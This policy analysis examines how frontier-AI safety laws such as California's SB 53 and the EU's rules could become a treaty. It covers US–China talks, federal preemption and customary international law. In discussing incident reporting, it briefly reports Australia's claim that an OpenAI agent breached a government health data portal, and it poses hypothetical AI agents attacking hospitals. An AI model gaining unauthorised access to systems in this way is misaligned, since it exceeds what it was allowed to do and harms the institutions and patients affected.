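Countries that took no part in the negotiations can join later, but only with unanimous approval, according to LexBlog. The Committee on Artificial Intelligence has concentrated its outreach on Latin America and Africa. Uruguay signed in September 2025, and Brazil, Chile, Ghana and South Korea were among the countries interested in becoming observers. If these countries joined, they would strengthen a claim of general practice more than another signature from a country preparing to join the EU would.

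The conference could also adopt additional agreements, called protocols, that impose stricter duties, including on companies, but it is much less likely to close the gap on national security. EU governments have told the Commission not to discuss that subject or take a position on it at the conference's meetings, so the EU could not support a change even if other parties proposed one.

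## How could national rules on frontier AI be turned into a treaty?

The Framework Convention contains no duties specific to frontier developers, so governments that want them would have to add a protocol to it or negotiate another treaty. They could copy the duties that national laws already share, agree on principles first and add the numbers later, accept each other's safety tests, or pass laws whose strictest parts take effect only once other countries act.

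### Copying shared duties

Negotiators could start by listing the duties that existing laws share. The EU and US state laws all require developers to assess severe risks, document how they limit those risks, protect model weights and report the worst incidents. Negotiators would then rewrite each duty as an obligation on governments, so that "a developer must report" becomes "each party must require developers to report". Before ratifying, a country would compare its own law with the treaty and fill any gaps.

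The official commentary on the OECD's bribery convention sets a standard of "functional equivalence" between national laws, so each country could ban foreign bribery through its own criminal code. A similar AI treaty would require almost no changes from the EU. The United States would have more to do, because a treaty normally binds a whole country and only three US states have frontier AI laws.

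A treaty made this way would be only as strict as the least strict law it was based on, so its duties would be closer to those in US state laws than to those in EU law.

### Principles first, numbers later

A framework treaty sets general duties and creates a conference of its parties, which negotiates protocols with the details. A protocol binds only the countries that accept it. For frontier AI, the framework might commit countries to prevent severe harm from models developed on their territory, and a protocol might set the compute threshold and the reporting deadline.

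A framework convention followed by protocols suits a subject on which governments agree about the danger before they agree about the remedy. The ozone convention of 1985 set no limits on CFCs, and the Montreal Protocol added them two years later. But a government can also take credit for joining the convention and then refuse a protocol that would cost it money. The approach worked less well for climate change, where governments adopted a framework convention in 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, but the United States never ratified the protocol.

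The Council of Europe's AI treaty could serve as the framework, but it excludes national security, and China could join only if all existing parties agreed.

### Accepting each other's tests

Under mutual recognition, regulators agree on what a test must cover and who is qualified to run it, and accept each other's results. Since 2019, American and EU drug regulators have relied on each other's inspections of many medicine factories, though each still decides for itself whether to approve a drug. Similarly, if a British laboratory tested whether a model helps people make biological weapons, the EU's AI Office could use the result and still make its own judgment of the developer's safeguards.

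*International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) reports on a meeting of experts convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a University of Oxford research group, and proposes that Britain write this approach into its own law. Britain would rely on credible assurances from foreign regulators and keep the power to act directly in an emergency. As a backstop, the law could apply to any company whose AI might foreseeably do Britain substantial harm.

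The proposal could begin without a treaty, because a British statute could recognise foreign regulators and give other governments a text to copy. But Caputo and colleagues accepted that no country can build an international system of evaluators alone. The idea is untested because Britain still has no general AI law.

Regulators would find it hard to accept each other's existing checks, because an Illinois audit of a company's compliance measures something different from an EU evaluation of its model. They must also trust each other, which is a serious difficulty between the United States and China.

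*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes certifying countries to deal with the problem of trust. A new international organisation would set minimum standards and check whether each government enforced them on the companies in its territory. The idea comes partly from aviation, where ICAO audits how governments supervise airlines. National regulators would still license, inspect and punish companies. A country with a law like SB 53 would therefore already have some of the rules and enforcement it needed, but the organisation would decide whether they met its standards.

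Certified countries could refuse to sell specialised chips to uncertified countries or import products that rely on their AI. This would give even a reluctant government a reason to regulate. The United States already restricts chip sales to China, but to keep its lead rather than to encourage regulation. In November 2026 it also restricted remote access to advanced chips, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported. Under a certification scheme, China could expect to buy such chips once it regulated its developers properly, but the United States has shown no interest in such an arrangement.

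### Laws that wait for other countries

A legislature that fears foreign competition could pass a law now but delay its strictest duties. Ordinary duties, such as keeping a safety framework, would start at once. A stricter duty, such as SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, would start only after an official certified that certain other countries had enacted the same duty, and would lapse if those countries repealed theirs. None of the three US state laws on frontier AI has such a clause.

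The American and Chinese bans would each have to depend on the other country *enacting* its ban. If each ban started only once the other was in force, neither would ever start.

The protection of computer chip layouts is a precedent for turning national rules into a treaty. In 1984 the United States protected chip layouts against copying, but foreign owners generally got this protection only if their own countries offered Americans similar protection or were moving towards it. Japan passed a law in 1985, and a European Community directive of 1986 required member states to do the same. In 1994 the WTO's agreement on intellectual property made the protection a treaty obligation. However, foreign companies wanted what the American law offered, whereas an AI law that waits for other countries to adopt similar rules offers a rival government only the assurance that others will accept the same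 burden. That might persuade a government worried about competition, but not one that doubts frontier AI is dangerous.

Matching national laws would give treaty negotiators an agreed text. Each country could still repeal its own law, but a treaty could make repeal a breach. US states have less freedom to use this method. In *Zschernig v. Miller* (1968), the US Supreme Court refused to apply an Oregon law that made some foreigners' inheritances depend on how their countries treated Americans, because Oregon was intruding on foreign affairs.

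### Treaties built on a compute limit

Some researchers have drafted treaties that use compute thresholds to restrict development itself. *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) would ban training above an agreed amount of computation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and track AI chips to enforce the ban.

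These drafts take little from domestic law except the unit of measurement, which is training compute. In California and the EU, a developer that crosses a compute threshold has more duties, whereas a cap would forbid crossing it at all. The limit of 10^24 operations is a tenth of the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk and a hundredth of California's threshold, so it would forbid many models that neither jurisdiction now treats as especially dangerous.

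*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that is closer to existing law. Developers of models above its threshold would face audits of their models, security and management, and a network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if the risk was unacceptable. The audits resemble those in SB 1047, but no US state or EU law lets foreign institutes stop a company's work.

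### A sample treaty article

The duty to keep a safety framework and report serious incidents is probably the easiest to put into a treaty, because California and the EU already have versions of it. A short article might read:

1. Each party shall require any developer in its jurisdiction that trains a model above the threshold in the Annex to write, follow and update a framework for assessing and limiting severe risks.
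2. Each party shall require the developer to report a serious incident to a national authority within 72 hours of learning of it.
3. A party that learns of a serious incident likely to cause harm in another party shall warn that party without delay.
4. No party has to disclose model weights, training methods or information that would endanger its security.
5. The parties shall review each other's compliance every three years.

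The Annex could set the threshold at 10^26 operations as a minimum that both sides already meet. SB 53's revenue test would be harder to keep because it would exempt not only small companies but also a government laboratory that trains a very large model and sells nothing.

If the threshold is in an annex, the parties can change it without a new treaty, but they must agree on a procedure for doing so. Under the Montreal Protocol, a two-thirds majority can tighten limits on chemicals the protocol already covers, and the new limits bind every party. Under many shipping treaties, an amendment takes effect on a set date unless enough countries object, and those that object are not bound by it. Either method might suit the EU, where the Commission already has the power to change the threshold. California's legislature has kept that power for itself, and Congress would probably want the right to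 object to changes too.

"Serious incident" also needs a definition. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggested that one likely trigger for a warning would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. According to VOA, Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Triolo's trigger would cover that breach, but Chan's might not if the agent did no serious damage.

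If the definition did cover it, OpenAI would have 72 hours to tell an American authority, which would then warn Australia. But under SB 53, companies report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, so the United States would need a national contact point and a rule for passing reports on. Triolo said the United States and China would likewise first need domestic systems that make major companies report serious incidents, and probably technical staff to handle the warnings. An international office could collect the reports instead, which would help smaller countries but also give foreign spies a single target.

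Secrecy is difficult even if nobody shares the model's weights. To protect its hospitals, Australia would need to know how the agent got in, but the same details could help someone repeat the attack elsewhere. The warning could list the affected systems and the steps to block the agent, while the developer's full report stayed with its own government. Triolo thought the durability of a US–China channel would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

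Under paragraph 5, parties would check compliance as they do under the bribery convention, by examining each other's laws and enforcement. Reviewers could see whether a country had required companies to adopt frameworks and fined those that ignored them. They would have more trouble finding an incident that a developer had hidden or missed. A victim country such as Australia could partly check for such incidents by comparing the attacks it detected with the warnings it received.

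### The US-China dialogue

The most important official move so far is the AI dialogue between the United States and China, the two countries with the leading developers. China's commerce ministry said they first held it during trade talks in September 2026 (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). After President Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, the governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

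The announcement covered the same subject as paragraph 3 of the sample article but settled none of its terms. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reported that the White House gave no starting date for the channel, and that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share.

On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This could be a step towards mutual recognition, but sharing methods obliges neither country to require tests or accept the other's results. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. According to the Chinese account, the two countries would cooperate more on AI,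 but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported.

It is unclear whether the next exchange took place. udn's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, said both sides had confirmed it for 27 November. But in December Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, citing the South China Morning Post, said the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear. It added that Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, He Lifeng, did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting in Shenzhen.

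Neither government has publicly proposed binding terms for frontier developers, and no other government appears to have done so. Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A day after the Shenzhen meeting, he also said the two countries could work together on safeguards, as Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reported. China wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), but that preference does not settle what duties a treaty would impose.

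Some people outside the two governments have called for more. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, called for mandatory incident reporting and urged both countries to agree on what counts as an AI accident. Gilad Abiri argued in a Caixin opinion piece, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), that the dialogue should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, was less hopeful and told a panel that the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

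### Objections to a frontier AI treaty

Inspectors can look for the thousands of specialised chips and the large electricity supply that the biggest training runs need. Nobody can see from outside how many operations a run used, however, so many sceptics doubt that governments could verify a treaty. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that chips occasionally save a copy of the model's weights, so that inspectors could compare them with the training run the developer had declared. Such methods would need chipmakers' help and access to data centres. A treaty on safety frameworks could work with weaker checks than a treaty capping compute, because a country that failed to enforce the frameworks would gain much less than one that secretly broke the cap, which might gain a decisive lead.

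Military use is a harder problem. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA found no such agreement in the written statements, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor it. Biden and Xi had already agreed in 2024 that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

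Negotiators could leave most military systems out of an AI treaty. Governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster. It requires them to warn each other of reactor accidents that could affect other countries, but reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary. An AI treaty could similarly exempt systems built only for armed forces but still cover commercial models that armies buy. A government could still shield a favoured laboratory from the treaty by calling its work military.

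A fixed threshold would also become outdated quickly. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that continued, a developer two years from now could match today's model of 10^26 operations with about 1.25 × 10^25, far below the treaty's threshold. Lowering the threshold by vote would help, but it would also bring in more models that no longer count as advanced. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommended using computation as a first filter to pick models for closer examination. The treaty could therefore require each government to cover models below the threshold that prove as dangerous as those above it, much as the European Commission can now.

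Strict rules may also protect companies that are already ahead, because large developers can afford lawyers and auditors more easily than new ones. The sample article's high threshold exempts most small companies. For developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, Caputo and colleagues suggested free government evaluations and safety certificates.

Countries that are behind have a similar worry. According to Free Press Journal, Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount" and rejected calls from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to slow frontier development. A compute cap could preserve the American lead if it stopped Chinese developers from training models as large as those American companies already had. A duty to keep a safety framework and report incidents would not limit model size, so China would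 have less reason to refuse it.

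## What stops California's rules from becoming the position of the United States?

Only the federal government could bring the United States into a frontier AI treaty. California's legislature can write rules that a treaty might copy, but it cannot bargain over them with China or the EU. President Trump's administration has also spent a year trying to hold back state AI laws. By early December 2026, the administration had not displaced California's SB 53, and the leading bill in Congress contained many of the same duties.

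### What a US state may agree to

Article I, section 10 of the US Constitution bars US states from making treaties, even with Congress's approval. It allows them to make an "agreement or compact" with a foreign government if Congress consents. The Constitution doesn't explain how a treaty differs from an agreement or compact. In *Virginia v. Tennessee* (1893), a boundary dispute, the Supreme Court reasoned that agreements between US states need consent only if they might increase those states' power at the federal government's expense.

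If the same test applies to foreign governments, California could agree with Japan to exchange research on AI testing without asking Congress. A binding promise to keep SB 53 for ten years, in return for a similar promise from Japan, would probably need Congress's consent. A court might call that agreement a treaty, which Congress could not approve.

Under Article VI of the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties override conflicting state laws. Congress can expressly displace a state law, or a court can find that the law conflicts with a federal statute or regulates a field that Congress has reserved for the federal government. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Supreme Court upheld a federal law protecting migratory birds under a treaty with Britain, although Missouri claimed the power to regulate hunting within its borders. An AI treaty could therefore override parts of SB 53, though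 it could also spread them.

### State laws that interfere with foreign policy

Courts sometimes set aside a US state's law because it interferes with diplomacy. The Supreme Court went furthest in *Zschernig v. Miller* (1968), when it set aside Oregon's inheritance law because the state's judges had been passing judgment on communist governments, which it thought could cause diplomatic trouble. The Court did not rely on a conflict with any statute or treaty, and the Justice Department had said that the law did not unduly interfere with foreign relations. The Court has not rested a decision on that reasoning alone since.

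*Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000) involved a clearer conflict. In 1996 Massachusetts made it harder for companies that did business with Burma to sell to state agencies. Three months later Congress passed its own sanctions, which the president could ease or tighten. The Court struck down the Massachusetts law because it penalised companies whatever the president decided, which weakened his bargaining position. The EU and Japan had also complained about the law at the WTO.

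*American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) concerned a California law that required insurers to disclose policies they or their affiliates had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, so that Holocaust survivors and their heirs could claim on them. President Bill Clinton had meanwhile agreed with Germany on a fund to pay claims, and his officials preferred to settle them through an international commission. The Supreme Court struck down California's law by five votes to four, even though the agreement with Germany did not expressly forbid such laws.

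*Garamendi* is the closest of these cases to SB 53, because both laws make companies disclose information. If the United States and China agreed to keep developers' safety methods confidential, the Justice Department could argue that California's duty to publish safety frameworks undermined the deal. But the Court has since read *Garamendi* narrowly. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), it held that President George W. Bush could not order Texas to obey a judgment of the International Court of Justice, and described the earlier cases as being about settling claims. Unlike the Oregon and Massachusetts laws, SB 53 also does not single out any foreign country.

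### Why SB 53 has a good chance in court

California has won cases like this too. It used to tax multinational companies on a share of their worldwide income, which angered Britain and other governments. The Supreme Court upheld the tax in *Barclays Bank v. Franchise Tax Board* (1994) because Congress had chosen not to ban it and federal officials' criticism of it did not have the force of law. By the same reasoning, a president's opposition alone would not invalidate SB 53.

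Another objection is that California regulates the rest of the country. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), farmers challenged California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens. Almost all of that pork came from other states. The Supreme Court rejected the farmers' argument that a state law is nearly always invalid if in practice it controls business in other states. A company that sells in many states must normally obey the laws of each.

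Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, told a House subcommittee that the pork decision does not protect US state laws on frontier models (*Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier*, 2025). A farmer can raise some pigs for California and others for Ohio, but a developer cannot afford 50 separate training runs, so one US state's training rules would change the model that everyone uses. Frazier also argued that frontier models fall exclusively under federal authority because of their national security risks, even while Congress does nothing. He would leave US states to regulate how people use AI.

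His point about training is right, but it is a weaker objection to SB 53 than it would have been to SB 1047's ban on releasing dangerous models, because a developer can publish the framework SB 53 requires without training a second model. His other argument would give the federal government's silence the effect of a statute, which is hard to reconcile with *Barclays*.

Companies have other constitutional arguments. The pork decision left in place the rule that a state law is invalid if its burden on trade between US states clearly exceeds its local benefits. xAI relied on that rule, and on free speech, when it sued Colorado over a law on discrimination by AI, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law*. It has also sued California over AB 2013, a law on disclosing training data, as Simpson reported in *xAI v. Bonta*.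 Because SB 53 compels companies to publish information, the free speech argument may threaten it more than the foreign affairs cases do.

### The federal campaign against state AI laws

Congress first considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

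Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It directed the Attorney General to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it also directed the Commerce Department to identify state laws that conflict with federal AI policy and to withhold some broadband funding from the states that have them. The department missed its 11 March 2026 deadline for publishing the list, as Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* noted.

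The order does not repeal any state law. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* contrasts it with the federal law that deregulated airlines, in which Congress itself barred US states from controlling fares and routes. The task force has to win in court. CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations* reported that the task force planned to argue that state laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce or conflict with existing federal rules. The second argument is weak against SB 53 as long as no federal statute covers the same subject.

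The Justice Department joined xAI's case against Colorado on 24 April 2026, which Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* described as apparently the department's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order. According to CNA's *US Justice Department intervenes in xAI challenge to Colorado tech law*, the department argued that Colorado's law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it made companies guard against unintended discrimination but allowed some discrimination to promote diversity. That argument would not work against SB 53, which is about catastrophic risk.

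No court decided the question. Colorado's governor signed a milder replacement on 14 May, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The lawsuit may have encouraged the change, but Colorado's legislators were already trying to amend the law. In July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override state laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, replied that the agency has no power to preempt state law.

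Political pressure seems to have done more than litigation to stop state AI laws. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a Utah frontier AI bill. The bill had the same compute threshold as SB 53 and a similar revenue test, and had passed a House committee without dissent. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reported that it then died in the Senate. Both the bill's author and the Senate leader were Republicans, so this kind of pressure may not work on Democratic legislatures such as Illinois's, which passed its own law five months later.

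### What the White House accord shows

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, according to NDTV Profit's report on the signing.

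Like the Illinois law, the accord calls for outside auditors. This suggests that the administration objects more to the legal force of some safety rules than to their content.

Other federal decisions in 2026 follow the same preference. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the think tank CSIS, the administration considered compulsory government checks after Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April. The order Trump issued in June only invited companies to give the government early access to their models. But the administration does use compulsion to control foreigners' access. On 12 June it issued an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using two Anthropic models.

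The accord does little for a treaty. The companies made their promises to the president, and the United States promised nothing to other countries.

### What foreign governments can rely on

Under the rules on divided practice, other countries have to weigh SB 53 against what Washington says and does, and they also have to consider that Congress could override it at any time. Suppose the EU agreed to accept a Californian safety report in place of the one its own rules require. If Congress then preempted the law behind the report, California could not restore it. The EU would have no complaint against the United States, because the United States had promised it nothing.

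Only the president can negotiate a treaty for the United States. A formal treaty also needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, and the president can still decline to ratify it after they consent. Presidents make some other international agreements with the approval of simple majorities in both houses of Congress, or on their own authority. Every route requires the president, so California could not commit the country to an AI treaty that Trump opposed, even with the support of its members of Congress and the Senate.

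The November 2026 elections do not change this. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will have a 56 to 44 majority in the new Senate and at least 259 seats in the House. Even if Trump submitted a treaty, it would need 67 votes if every senator voted, so at least 11 Republicans would have to support it.

### From state law to federal law

California's best chance of influencing a treaty is for Congress to copy its law. A future president could then offer other countries rules that already applied nationwide.

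The first serious federal bill began as a draft that would have preempted state AI laws for three years. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released the draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reported that more than 200 state legislators, almost equally divided between the parties, asked Congress to remove the preemption. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet for frontier AI safety, but thought its preemption was so broad that the bill would do more harm than good.

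In July the two sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, it uses SB 53's compute threshold and nearly the same definition of a catastrophe. Large developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework and report serious incidents. They would also need a yearly audit, as in Illinois.

The bill is stricter than SB 53 in several ways. Developers would have to report the theft of a model's weights even if nobody had died or been injured. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed outside body to judge whether their precautions were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model for 45 days on a preliminary finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, or for 90 days on a full finding. SB 1047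 would have left a similar judgment to the courts.

The July bill would still have stopped US states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. The word "new" could be read to mean that existing laws would remain in force, but the summary lists the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the clause's targets.

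On 19 November, Trahan proposed replacing this with "floor preemption", which would keep stricter state laws in force and override weaker ones. If Congress set a seven-day reporting deadline, for example, Illinois could keep its 72-hour deadline, but California's ordinary 15-day deadline would be too long. The bill would need to specify who decides which law is stricter, because a state's law might require faster reports but cover fewer incidents. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November.

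Preemption can sometimes help a rule's chances abroad. A strong federal law that replaced SB 53 would unite American practice and give diplomats a clear text to work from. But a moratorium that imposed no federal duties would remove the main American laws on frontier safety. A federal law that set a minimum and let states do more would suit a treaty well, since treaties usually work the same way for countries.

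There is good evidence that state laws are shaping the federal debate in 2026. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute said that the FRONTIER Act "builds on state regulations in many ways". Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that even Doug Fiefia, who wrote the failed Utah bill and opposes broad preemption, thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

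The evidence that Congress will pass such a law is much weaker. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows the bill still in committee in September, and the United States had no comprehensive AI law in early December. Bills lapse when a Congress ends in January, so Trahan would have to introduce hers again. Lau and colleagues noted that Obernolte had not agreed to her changes. Without Republican support, the bill would not get the 60 votes usually needed to end debate in the Senate, or the two-thirds of each house needed to override a veto.

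A federal law would also not settle the American position abroad. Congress might have to press several presidents before one secured a treaty, as it did with foreign bribery. The July summary of the FRONTIER Act does not mention negotiations with other countries. Adding an instruction to seek similar duties abroad would be a small change to the bill and would do more for a treaty than another state law modelled on SB 53.

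### What California can do for itself

California already works with foreign governments, mostly on climate policy. Since 2014 it has linked its carbon market with Quebec's, so companies in either market can use emission permits from the other. The Trump administration sued in 2019, arguing that the agreement was an unlawful treaty or compact and interfered with foreign policy. A federal judge in California rejected these claims in two 2020 rulings. He found that either side could change its own programme or leave, and that the federal government had not identified a clear foreign policy that the link contradicted. The government appealed but dropped the case after President Biden took office, so no higher court has reviewed the rulings.

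The Quebec agreement was lawful partly because either side could leave it, but that freedom also limits what such agreements can achieve. California can coordinate its rules with a foreign government as long as neither is firmly committed to keeping them.

California has also made looser agreements. In 2013 the governor signed a memorandum on climate cooperation with China's main economic planning agency. In 2015 California and the German state of Baden-Württemberg started the Under2 Memorandum of Understanding, a non-binding climate pledge that regional governments on several continents later joined. A similar pledge on frontier AI could include places that host developers or large data centres, though most regional governments have less power over AI companies than California does.

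Regulators can also cooperate directly. The EU opened an office in San Francisco in 2022 to deal with technology companies and American officials. In 2024 California's privacy agency signed a declaration of cooperation with its French counterpart on joint research and sharing experience. Neither step created duties for AI developers. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53, could make a similar arrangement with the EU's AI Office. The two offices could agree on a common reporting form and on what a first report should contain.

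Sharing the reports themselves would be harder. SB 53 lets California's officials share them with the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, but does not mention foreign regulators. If an AI agent from San Francisco attacked a hospital in Lyon, the French authorities might have to get California's report through the federal government. The legislature could add trusted foreign regulators to the list, with protections for trade secrets and security. It could also let developers meet California's reporting duty with an equivalent report to the EU, as SB 53 already allows for federal rules.

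## Does any AI safety rule already meet the test for customary law?

Customary international law can bind a country that hasn't signed a treaty, so in principle it could bind the United States without a president's signature. But no AI safety rule had become custom by December 2026. The rule with the most support in national law is that countries must require companies to disclose AI-generated content. Far fewer legislatures have required frontier developers to keep a safety framework or report serious incidents. And governments have almost never claimed that international law requires any of these rules.

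### How many countries have such laws?

No official register lists every country's AI laws. The legal scholar Harlan Cohen wrote in 2012 that looking at the practice of two hundred countries "seems impractical if not impossible". Deeks and Hollis quote him in *Large Language Models and International Law* and suggest that AI language models could do much of this work, although the models sometimes invent evidence.

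The counts in the table are therefore minimums. They cover national and EU laws in force in December 2026 and are shown as a share of the UN's 193 members. They leave out the United States, where only individual states have passed such laws.

| Candidate rule | Countries with binding law | Share of UN members | Separate legislators | United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers must keep a safety framework | 28: the EU's 27 members and South Korea | 15% | 2 | California's law is in force; China appears to have no equivalent |
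| Developers must report serious incidents | 28: the EU's 27 members and Vietnam | 15% | 2 | California's law is in force; China has a general duty to report cybersecurity incidents |
| Companies must disclose AI content or interaction | 32: the EU's 27 members, China, India, Kazakhstan, South Korea and Vietnam | 17% | 6 | Some US states have laws; China has detailed national rules |

The three shares look similar because the EU's 27 members dominate each one. Since those members share one law, the number of separate lawmaking bodies is a better guide to how many governments chose the rule for themselves.

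### Safety frameworks

The count of 28 is generous, because the EU asks for a written framework only in its voluntary Code of Practice. Under a strict definition of the rule, a lawyer could cite only South Korea, for its risk management plans, and California. It would be wiser to define the rule loosely, as a duty to make frontier developers manage severe risks, because all of these laws fit that definition.

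Even the looser rule lacks support from the countries it affects most. The United States has roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent, according to a UN panel's figures cited in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). President Trump's order of June 2026 sets up a voluntary early-access scheme and expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), so US federal practice points away from a duty to regulate.

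Since 2023, China has required security assessments for generative AI services that could influence public opinion. These assessments are mostly about content and do not require developers to plan for losing control of a model.

### Incident reports

Vietnam's AI law requires developers and providers to notify the authorities of serious incidents, whatever the size of the model. The EU's and California's duties on model developers cover only the most capable models.

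China's rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, give most network operators four hours to report a major incident. If an AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's network, these rules would require the hospital, but not the agent's developer, to report the attack. China's practice is therefore better evidence of a duty to report cyberattacks than of a reporting duty on AI developers.

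A lawyer might instead start from an older rule. In *Corfu Channel*, the International Court of Justice held that Albania should have warned approaching ships about the mines in its waters. If countries must already warn others of a known danger, that duty might also cover a dangerous AI agent.

Pomson (2023), in *Methodology of identifying customary international law applicable to cyber activities*, rejects this way of extending old rules. He argues that a customary rule, unlike a treaty, has no text to interpret, because it consists only of practice that countries have accepted as law. An old precedent helps only if no significant feature distinguishes it from the new case, and a minefield in one country's waters differs a good deal from software that can copy itself abroad. Most of the recent scholars he discusses disagree with him and would interpret a customary rule in light of its purpose.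 On their view, a rule whose purpose is to prevent avoidable deaths might cover both the minefield and the software.

Even that broader view would not establish the candidate rule. Albania had to pass on what it already knew. A duty to make private companies report goes further, because it requires a government to find things out. In practice, a government cannot warn anyone about an incident it never hears of, but a court would still need evidence that countries accept a duty to make companies report.

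### Disclosure and labels

China's labelling rules are among the most detailed. China has required labels on some realistic synthetic content since January 2023, and a fuller set of measures took effect on 1 September 2025. Providers must attach a visible or audible label and add a hidden mark to the file's metadata. Platforms check uploads and label a video as AI-generated if the metadata identifies it as such. If the file has no mark but the platform detects signs of AI, it labels the video as suspected synthetic content. Users may ask the provider for a file without the visible label if they accept responsibility for labelling it, and the provider must keep a record for at least six months.

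The EU's transparency rules began to apply on 2 August 2026. Providers must put machine-readable marks on synthetic output, and those who use AI to make a deepfake must disclose that they did. Providers must also ensure that people are told when they are dealing with a chatbot, unless it is obvious. South Korea and Vietnam impose similar duties, and so does Kazakhstan, whose AI law took effect in January 2026. India amended its internet rules a month later to make platforms label synthetic content.

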